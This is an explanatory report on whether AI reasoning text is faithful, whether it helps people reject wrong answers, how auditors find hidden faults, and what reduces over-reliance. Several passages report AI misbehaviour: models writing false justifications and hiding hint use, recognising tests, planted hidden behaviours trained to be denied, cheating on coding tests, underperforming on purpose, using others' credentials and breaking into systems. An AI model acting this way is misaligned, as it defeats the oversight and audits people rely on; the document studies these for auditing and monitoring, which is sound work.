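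The measured rate depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young's main figures come from an AI judge that decided whether the text relied on the hint to reach its answer. A second method, which began by searching for phrases such as "the professor believes", gave a rate of 97.3 percent for the professor hint, compared with 53.9 percent from the judge. Many texts apparently mentioned the professor without treating his opinion as a reason for the answer.

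People who read only the final answer are even less likely to see the hint mentioned. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5 percent of the reasoning texts referred to the hint, compared with 28.6 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 percent and zero.

Training can make the omissions worse. In another of Chen's experiments, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the models often wrote false justifications for those answers. Young reports that the models mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time.

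Models also write unfaithful text when nobody has planted a hint. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites research in which a model could answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X. Each answer may come with sensible-looking reasoning, but something other than the comparison must have affected at least one of them. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared the reasoning a model wrote when it gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. The two texts were 96 percent as similar to each other as texts that led to the same answer. The exception was GPT-4o, whose reasoning changed when its answer did.

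### Does leaving out a hint make the text unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests misclassify incomplete text as unfaithful. Any short account of a huge computation must omit something. A professor's opinion might lead a model to look for arguments for option B, find one, and choose B because of it. The argument would then be a real cause of the answer, even if the text never mentions the professor.

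Zaman and Srivastava's main experiments used three small models. At least 80 percent of the texts were unfaithful by the hint test. The researchers then replaced each of those texts with three dots. This changed more than 20 percent of the answers in many settings, and 60 percent in one. The deleted text must have contributed to those answers, although it had not mentioned the hint.

Zaman and Srivastava also had the models answer each question many times. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the hint was close to 90 percent for one model and below 50 percent for the other two. Extra attempts made little difference for hints in data tags or visual markings. Zaman and Srivastava take the increase with the professor hint as a sign that the models were leaving out a detail they could have included. But a model that mentioned the hint in just 13 percent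 of its texts would have an 89 percent chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts, and a user normally reads only one text.

Their argument is a good reason not to treat a 25 percent score as proof that 75 percent of the reasoning is fake. It is less reassuring to someone who wants to know whether an improper influence affected the answer. That person needs the text to mention the influence, so an incomplete text is as unhelpful as an unfaithful one.

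### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether people can work out how the sentences in a reasoning text depend on one another. It used texts that two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, wrote while solving 15 school-level maths problems.

To find the real dependencies, the researchers chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, left the others in place and had the model write the target again. They removed randomness from the model's output, so any change had to come from the deletion. If the new sentence meant something different, the target depended on the deleted sentence. They repeated this for each earlier sentence except the one immediately before the target.

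One of the problems concerns James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The question is how many metres he runs in a week. The target sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." Participants had to choose which of four earlier sentences would change it if removed:

- A, which opens with "Okay, let's see" and notes that James is doing sprints
- B, which repeats the numbers in the problem, including the 60 metres
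- C, "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D, "First, let's understand the components here."

The right answer is C, although B is the natural guess because it gives the length of a sprint, 60 metres. The model could do without B because it could still read that length in the original problem. When the researchers removed C, the model stopped listing the facts one by one and began a sentence about what it should find first. The researchers showed participants the start of this sentence as a clue.

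Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered 50 such questions. They chose correctly 29 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. The best participant scored 48 percent. Participants did no better if they had a background in science or technology, used AI frequently, or spent more time on a question.

On half of the questions, at least 50 percent of people chose the same sentence, but that sentence was right only about 40 percent of the time. People scored 38 percent on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21 percent on Qwen-3's. The score for Qwen-3 is below chance, which suggests that its texts led people to the wrong sentences rather than just leaving them to guess.

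The test leaves open whether people can use reasoning text to spot a wrong answer, because both models solved all 15 problems correctly. A teacher can see that a student's line "3 × 60 = 190" is wrong without knowing which earlier line led the student to multiply.

The sentence-removal method measures how deleting a sentence changes what the model writes next, even if the answer stays the same. Deleting C changed the text that followed, but the model would probably still have reached the right total of 540 metres, because it had all the numbers. When a fact appears in two places, deleting either one may change nothing, so the method can count both as unimportant. Someone who picked B may have correctly understood that the calculation needs the 60 metres.

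Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured influence on the final answer instead. They stopped a model before and after each step, let it finish the problem 50 times from each point, and calculated

importance of a step = chance of reaching the final answer after the step − chance before it

In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and should check again. This did not change its chance of reaching its final answer. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A. The two steps look similar, but the later one exposed a wrong sign and raised that chance from 52 to 94 percent.

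Du and colleagues asked AI judges to pick out the important steps. The more capable judges beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score the measurements allowed. A judge trained specifically for the task did fairly well when the reasoning ended in a wrong answer but poorly when it ended in a right one. So AI judges have difficulty with this task, as human readers do. The wording of a step doesn't fully reveal how much it matters, although it seems to reveal more when the model is going wrong.

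### Does reasoning text help people reject wrong answers?

Most users want to know whether to accept the answer, not which sentence caused which. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied this decision using maths, physics and chemistry problems from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished high school, expecting them to be able to follow an explanation but not solve the problems themselves.

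The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other groups also saw either the full reasoning text, a summary of it, an argument for the answer, or arguments for and against it. A different model wrote the arguments afterwards.

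| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Reasoning text | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that reasoning text persuades people to accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Compared with the answer alone, the full text reduced under-reliance (rejecting right answers) from about 40 to 25 percent and left over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) at 54 percent. Only the one-sided argument increased over-reliance, and by just four points. False trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw only the answer,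 at 47.3 percent, compared with 41.9 percent for the reasoning text and 40.9 percent for the two-sided arguments.

The two-sided arguments were the only format with which people accepted more right answers and noticeably fewer wrong ones. But each percentage for right or wrong answers is based on only about 100 judgements, so a difference of up to about 14 points between two groups could be chance. The seven-point fall in over-reliance is well within that range, and the 15-point rise for the reasoning text is barely outside it.

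Which format works better may also depend on how accurate the model is. The reasoning text and the two-sided arguments tied in this experiment, where half of the answers were wrong. If the model were right nine times out of ten, and people still accepted right answers and wrong answers at the rates seen in the experiment, they would judge 72 percent of answers correctly with the reasoning text and 66 percent with the two-sided arguments. If the model were usually wrong, the two-sided arguments would do better.

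People were poor judges of which explanations told them something about the model. In 83 percent of cases, they said the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterward. They said the same of the actual reasoning text in 56.5 percent of cases. Feeling that they understood the reasoning was no sign that the answer was right. When people found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted 87 percent of the answers and judged 56 percent correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted 36 percent and judged 67 percent correctly.

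### Three kinds of advice for radiologists

Experts may get more from written reasoning because they can compare it with what they know. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

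| Advice | Advice correct | Radiologists' gain over no advice | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points | 25–31% |
| List of five (first choice) | 65% | 2.5 points | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation that came with the wrong diagnosis was itself correct.

Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results and was the only type of output with a statistically significant gain over the control group. It beat the plain diagnosis by 7.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 14.2). Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped radiologists recognise and correct the model's mistakes.

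The table gives little support for that explanation. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a plain diagnosis. The difference was clearer for right advice, which they followed 91 to 94 percent of the time with the reasoning and 81 to 90 percent without it.

GPT-4's advice was also better when it was asked to reason step by step, with one more correct diagnosis in 20 than in the plain format. If radiologists accepted that extra diagnosis nine times out of ten and would otherwise have missed it, it would account for 4.5 of the 7.2 points. The step-by-step format still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But they found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where the advice was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. That comparison left out many of the cases where advice could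 have made a difference, so it doesn't rule out a benefit from the reasoning.

The list did worst even though doctors routinely consider several possible diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options can look complete, so a radiologist stops thinking of others. The list also gave only brief reasons for each option, unlike the two-sided arguments in Palod's experiment, which gave people reasons to doubt the answer.

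In both experiments, people accepted right answers more readily when they saw reasoning text than when they saw only the answer, but the reasoning did little or nothing to help them reject wrong ones. This helps when people tend to dismiss good advice, as radiologists have done in other studies, but it does little to prevent over-reliance.

### Why the text is still useful evidence

A step in a model's written reasoning can be worth checking regardless of why the model wrote it. If the model supports a diagnosis by citing a dark spot on the left lung, a radiologist can look at the scan and reject that diagnosis if the spot isn't there. She doesn't need to know whether the model used the spot to reach its answer. In this case, the written reasoning is more reliable as an argument about the patient than as an account of how the model reached the diagnosis.

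The reasoning a model writes can also be good evidence about the model, especially when it is incriminating. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that people can monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They accept that some misbehaviour will go unnoticed, as it does with every other known method of oversight, and recommend using the text alongside other safeguards. Exame reports tests in which reading the text helped to identify problems that a monitor had missed when it saw only the model's actions. Barez and colleagues also want people to keep using the text for monitoring, as long as they verify it before treating it as an explanation.

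Two findings support this view. In Young's experiment, the reasoning texts acknowledged hints about cheating more often than hints about a professor's opinion, and cheating is the most important thing for a monitor to detect. Du and colleagues also cite research suggesting that reasoning text tends to be faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. A model that can answer an easy question in a single step may write anything beforehand. On a hard problem, it may have to store intermediate results in the text, where a person can read them.

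If the written reasoning doesn't mention a hint, that is weaker evidence, but it still has some value. Suppose an improper hint changes one answer in five, and the model never credits a hint that had no effect. If the model mentions the hint in 70 percent of the cases where it changed the answer, then when the hint goes unmentioned, the chance that it changed the answer falls from 20 to 7 percent. If the model mentions it in 25 percent of those cases, the chance falls only to 16 percent. An auditor would need to know the rate for the model and the kind of influence in question.

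Reasoning text may also become a less complete record, because recent models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

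## What can auditors find, and what do they miss?

An audit is a planned investigation of a system to find its faults. Auditors may work for the developer, a customer such as a hospital, a regulator or an outside research group. They can collect thousands of cases, pick out unusual ones and repeat a test months later. Auditors have found serious faults this way in software that hospitals were already using. But they also miss a lot, and an audit that finds no faults can be weak evidence that the system has none.

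### What each level of access reveals

An auditor first has to decide what would count as a fault. For the bank's loan model, the fault might be that the bank refuses women more often than men who are just as likely to repay. After that, what she can find depends largely on how much the system's owner lets her see.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Faults she can find | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
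| Outputs only | Submit inputs of her choice, or study past decisions | Wrong outputs and systematic errors, if she knows the right answers; falling accuracy, if she repeats the test | Behaviour triggered by an input she doesn't think of |
| White-box access | Inspect and alter parameters and internal activity | Signs of a behaviour that no output has yet shown | A badly chosen target for the model's predictions |
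| Documents and training data | Read design decisions, training examples, earlier test results and incident logs | A badly chosen target, missing groups of people, likely shortcuts | What the model actually learned from the data |

With access only to the model's outputs, she can submit pairs of applications that are identical except for one fact, such as the applicant's sex. If the scores within a pair differ, the model responds to that fact. She doesn't need to know how the model works, but she has to think of testing that fact, just as the engineer in the X-ray experiment had to suspect the hospital tag.

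With white-box access, an auditor can look for behaviour that hasn't appeared in any output. She can see which features are active, for instance with a sparse autoencoder, and suppress some to see what changes. She can also use the gradient of an output to search for inputs that trigger a behaviour, which is more efficient than guessing. But the parameters contain no record of what the developer was trying to achieve, so she can't learn from them whether the model predicts the right thing.

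Auditors need documents about how a system was designed and trained. A patient group could criticise the liver score in 2015 without running it, because the five-year limit on survival was part of the design. Training data can also suggest what to test, such as the effect of a tag that appears only on X-rays from the hospital with the sickest patients.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier exercises in which teams of people audited language models that researchers had secretly altered. In one, three of four teams discovered the model's hidden objective. Those three had the model's parameters and training data, while the team that failed could only send it messages. In the other, outputs alone were not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed. Four teams are too few to measure how much each kind of access helps, but the results suggest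 that auditors who see only outputs can be at a serious disadvantage.

### What a clean set of tests proves

An auditor may run thousands of tests without seeing a single failure. Suppose the system fails in a fraction p of all uses, and she runs n independent tests drawn from the same mix of situations as real use. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so

chance of no failures = (1 − p)ⁿ

She can rule out a failure rate if it would make a clean run very unlikely. The usual convention is to rule out any rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The highest rate she can't rule out is therefore the one for which

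(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

An auditor who runs n tests and sees no failures can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 95 percent means that if the true rate were higher than 3/n, fewer than one in 20 auditors who ran these tests would see no failures.

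After 10,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 in 10,000. If people use the system a million times a day, it could still fail 300 times a day. The true number may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show that. The auditor would need three million clean tests to bring the limit down to one failure a day. If one of the 10,000 tests fails, the limit rises to about 4.7 in 10,000, or 470 failures a day. A company might tolerate that from a program that suggests film titles, but not from one that can delete customers' records.

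Even these limits depend on assumptions that real tests rarely meet. If the 10,000 tests consist of 100 situations, each worded in 100 ways, and the wording makes no difference to the result, the auditor has in effect run only 100 tests. The limit rises to about 3 percent, or 30,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every failure. If she or her grading software notices only half of them, 10,000 tests with no detected failures are consistent with as many as 600 failures a day.

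The assumption that the tests resemble real use is the hardest to satisfy. Suppose 2 percent of real uses involve very long conversations, the tests include none, and the system fails in 5 percent of such conversations. It will fail 1,000 times a day, more than three times the supposed limit, and testing more short conversations won't reveal these failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that a developer can't test a model in every situation that might arise. The company therefore also monitors models in real use, but its monitors can miss misbehaviour, and a rare failure may take a long time to occur.

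### When a model can recognise a test

Language models can sometimes tell that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic thinks its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, raised a similar doubt in March 2026 about the alignment tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, auditors can't learn from those tests how it behaves the rest of the time, however many it passes.

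Tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI studied models that often reason about what a test is looking for, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so a developer could use the scores to compare models even though the tests overstated their failure rates.

More realistic tests can reduce the problem, but a more capable model may spot clues that an earlier one missed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* concluded in May 2026 that current oversight depends on properties of AI systems that may not last.

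Auditors can search for rare failures that random testing would probably miss. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to alter a task, watch how the model responds and adapt their next attempt. These agents have caught models using other people's credentials to finish a task and making up replacement records without telling the user. But the agents choose the hardest cases they can find, so the share of attempts that make the model fail doesn't estimate how often it fails in real use, and the 3/n rule doesn't apply if they find no failures.

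### Two audits of health software

Many American hospitals and insurers use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra care to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues audited one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019). The software gave each patient a risk score, and the hospital in the study automatically put forward patients in the top 3 percent. The researchers found that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cutoff, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients.

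The fault arose because the developer had trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. Care for Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker to get the same score as a white patient.

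Some standard tests would have missed this. The model predicted costs about equally well for both groups, so an auditor who compared its predictions with actual costs would have seen little wrong. It also didn't use race as an input, so changing only a patient's race wouldn't have exposed the problem.

The researchers found the disparity without the model's parameters because they had the scores, costs, diagnoses, test results and recorded race of nearly 50,000 patients, and knew what the developer had trained the model to predict. They estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those automatically put forward from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The developer confirmed the disparity in its own national data. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced their measure of the bias by 84 percent.

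An outside test also found that the Epic Sepsis Model performed worse than Epic had claimed. The test measured AUC, the share of pairs, one patient with sepsis and one without, in which the model gives the patient with sepsis the higher risk score. Random guessing would score 0.5. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reported an AUC of 0.63 at the University of Michigan's hospital, compared with Epic's figure of 0.76 to 0.83.

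The Michigan team had the scores the software calculated every 15 minutes during each patient's stay, and medical records showing who developed sepsis and when. With the treatment records, the researchers could also check whether doctors would have learned anything new from the alerts. Of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis, the model identified only 183 whom doctors had not promptly treated with antibiotics.

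Hospitals already keep these records, so others could have run the same test. But the scores and outcomes did not show why the model did worse in Michigan than in Epic's own tests. The patients may have been different, or the two teams may have defined sepsis differently. Draft American guidance recommends testing AI medical devices at three or more sites in different parts of the country (Baser, 2026, *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2*). This would make a single unusually favourable result less likely to mislead buyers.

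### Fifty-six models with something to hide

The health researchers could check each score against the patient's later illness. An auditor who suspects that a language model has a hidden behaviour has no such record to check against, and may not know what kind of behaviour to look for.

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 language models, to measure how well auditors can find hidden behaviours. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each model, making four models for each behaviour, all based on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some models flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and some invented citations when asked for sources on AI safety. The researchers also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours.

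The auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It was told that each model it investigated had a planted behaviour, but not which one. It could always chat with the model as a person would, and in most runs it also had one extra tool. At the end of each run it made ten guesses at the behaviour, and an AI judge counted the run as a success if any of them was right. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. The table gives some of the results.

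| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Altered internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Many replies whose opening words a second AI model had supplied | 51.6% |
| Many messages that the model wrote as if it were the user | 53.2% |
| Many continuations of plain text, outside any chat | 58.0% |

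The best tool used a second AI model to write many varied plain-text openings and showed the agent how the altered model continued each one. When the agent had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with chat alone.

The tools that needed white-box access helped with some models, but did worse than the best tools that used only outputs. With chat alone, the agent identified one model's scepticism of AI regulation in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder it succeeded in eight, because the active features included AI governance and criticism of government, and the agent then asked about those subjects. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, and in 15 with each of two tools that used only outputs.

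Another behaviour was to give Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through chat, and no white-box tool helped. But when the agent made the models write the user's side of a conversation, they produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent compared how the models treated people from different AI companies, and found the favouritism in 15 of 16 runs with one model and 14 of 16 with another.

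The 58 percent figure probably makes the best tool look more useful than it would be in a real audit. Half the models had learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and the other half from example conversations. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may reproduce parts of them when it continues a piece of text. The best tool succeeded in about 85 percent of runs on these models, so it averaged about 31 percent on the others. On the hardest quarter of the models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which of these models best resemble the systems auditors will have to examine in future.

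The scoring was also generous. In the AI-regulation example, 16 runs with chat alone would have given a real auditor 160 guesses, of which perhaps one was right. She would have had no answer key to check them against, and wouldn't have known whether the model had a hidden behaviour.

### Why the evidence did not lead to the answer

Some tools produced good evidence, but the agent didn't turn it into a correct guess. Often it didn't use the tools. It never tried plain-text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where that tool was available. When it could choose the opening words of a model's reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway, so it learned little.

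Other tools distracted the agent. Petri runs a model through prepared scenarios, many of which give it opportunities for serious sabotage. After the agent read summaries of these tests, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did with chat alone. In half of those runs, it used its questions to test ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself. One planted behaviour was to withhold information from users who might harm animals. The agent discovered this in 60 of 64 runs with chat alone, but in only 37 with Petri. Petri did help with models that deferred to users who were wrong, raising the agent's successes from 17 to 41.

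Altering models' internal activity to make them more honest did more harm. The altered models often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

The agent sometimes had relevant evidence but didn't reach the right explanation. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only returned the answers the tests expected. A sparse autoencoder found features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for that kind of cheating. Another group of models grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for a desire to please the user.

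The right explanation is often easy to test once someone has proposed it, but thinking of it is hard because the evidence also fits many other explanations.

A stronger AI agent would probably make better use of the tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as agents improve. But the behaviours may have been unusually easy to find, because the researchers planted each one with brief, narrow training. A behaviour that emerges gradually during ordinary training may leave less obvious traces. So the results are more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how many hidden faults a real audit would find.

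### A search that missed some of the records

An auditor can also miss a fault by searching the wrong records. In 2026, Anthropic looked for cases where its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had given them access. The company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents.

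Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and the agent missed a set of them. Staff discovered the omission in August while gathering records for METR. The missing transcripts contained a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is much better evidence than the first search gave, though it still depends on how well the software and Claude recognised incidents. The fourth incident came to light before METR examined the records, so an outside review can be useful partly because the company has to prepare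 for it.

### What METR could conclude about Anthropic

Anthropic publishes reports on whether its models could cause a catastrophe. One concern is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm from other kinds of misalignment. It also lists reasons for doubt, including that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

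Three METR researchers examined this argument in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review "relatively lightweight". They could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, but they could not test the models themselves for faults that Anthropic had missed.

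Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk from its models as of July 2026 was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

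A reviewer can accept a conclusion and still doubt the tests behind it. Suppose she thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a model is badly misaligned, and sound models always pass the tests. A pass lowers her estimate to about 0.5 percent if the tests catch nine out of ten misaligned models, but only to about 4 percent if they catch one in five. She may still think the danger is low because the model isn't capable enough to do much damage, but that reason will get weaker as models become more capable.

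In November, METR reviewed another part of the same report, on the risks of AI systems automating AI research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). This time Anthropic supplied extensive private data as well as the internal report. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The two reviews covered different subjects, so we can't tell how much the extra access contributed to this more specific criticism.

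Reviewers can also get a company to strengthen its case. In May, METR (2026) judged that the equivalent section of Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, and METR updated its review to account for them.

### Evidence that readers cannot see

The public version of the August report leaves out some of what METR read. Examples in the internal version led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who had only the public report would have had too much confidence in the monitoring. METR corrects that impression in its review, but readers can't check whether the examples justify the criticism.

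The terms of a review also affect how much readers can learn from it. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or remove any part of it. Jurkovic and colleagues state that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions during its checks. The review's sharp criticism makes that easier to believe. But if companies generally have a veto, readers can't know how many unfavourable reviews went unpublished, and the published ones may give too favourable a picture.

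For the November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. Readers can therefore learn that something was removed, but not what it was. In a separate analysis published at the same time, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepted that the company had "redacted a lot" and made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also help competitors speed up, which would increase the risks that worried METR.

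That is a real reason for secrecy, and it applies most strongly to evidence about how to build better models. It applies less clearly to examples of failed monitoring, although publishing those could help someone evade the monitoring.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks secrecy is especially harmful at this stage because the field has no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. AI auditors have to rely on their own judgement much more than financial auditors, who can apply agreed accounting standards. Cotra argues that researchers can't develop proper standards for AI if they never see the evidence behind those judgements.

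## What helps people catch more faults?

Researchers have tried many ways to help people catch a model's mistakes, from a one-line warning to a second AI system that looks for errors. Most of these remedies make people more cautious, so a remedy helps only if people reject more of the model's wrong advice without also rejecting too much of its right advice.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing means designing an interface so that people have to think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt hasty judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) introduced it as a remedy for over-reliance on AI in *To Trust or to Think*. They suspected that people rarely study each explanation, but form a general opinion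 of the AI and follow or ignore it on that basis.

They showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75 percent of the meals. Three designs forced people to think:

- They chose first, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion.
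- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

Other participants either saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away or worked without AI. The table shows how well participants found the ingredient to replace.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
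| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing lowered over-reliance by 16 percentage points, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy barely changed, because people lost most of the gain on meals where the AI was right. Taken at face value, the averages imply that under-reliance, the share of those meals where people still failed to find the right ingredient, rose from about 28 percent when people saw the AI's advice immediately to about 33 percent with forcing, though a difference that small could be chance. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably.

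Buçinca and colleagues also found that forcing helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't. This gap appeared when they counted the whole task, including the choice of replacement, but both groups improved by a similar amount on the first step alone. People rated the forcing designs as more complex, and they tended to do better against wrong advice with designs they liked less. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, reports one researcher's view that people usually abandon consumer applications that demand this kind of effort, but doctors and lawyers may tolerate it.

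Later results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the measures that had a positive influence in the experiments they reviewed. But *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Making their own decision first also did not detectably help people resist the failing heart-sound system.

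Writing tasks show a similar problem. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), participants read a conversation and a document, then wrote a reply. Those who had to draft their own reply before seeing the AI's reply used less of the AI's text. The AI's invented statements still lowered the quality of the replies, so drafting first did not make people better at avoiding the AI's mistakes.

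The results are probably mixed because forcing gives people time but no new information. People without AI could find the right ingredient in about half of the meals where the AI was wrong, so many of those who stopped to think could come up with a good answer themselves. People who can't judge a patient's risk of violence on their own gain less from an extra 30 seconds.

Another approach is to show only part of an explanation, so that people have to complete the reasoning themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* describes two studies of this approach: 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network in one, and 210 corrected short texts in the other. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. Hiding part of an explanation seems to be a mistake in tasks like these, where a full explanation can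 make an answer easy to verify.

### Warning people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning is easy to give and should prompt people to compare an AI's advice with what they can see. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 616 people. Participants played doctors who had to diagnose an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. Whether the patient was ill or healthy depended on which colour was in the majority.

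An AI system labelled 60 samples and got ten wrong, all with the same 60–40 mix of colours. It was right about the samples with the reverse mix. Comparing how people responded to the two kinds of sample shows whether a warning made them reject good advice as well as bad.

| Message | Errors where the AI was wrong (warned / not warned) | Errors on the reverse mix, where it was right (warned / not warned) |
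|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% / 29% | 7% / 5% |
| Experiment 2: AI can be biased and make errors | 17% / 30% | 6% / 6% |
| Experiment 3: same message as in 2 | 32% / 35% | 5% / 3% |

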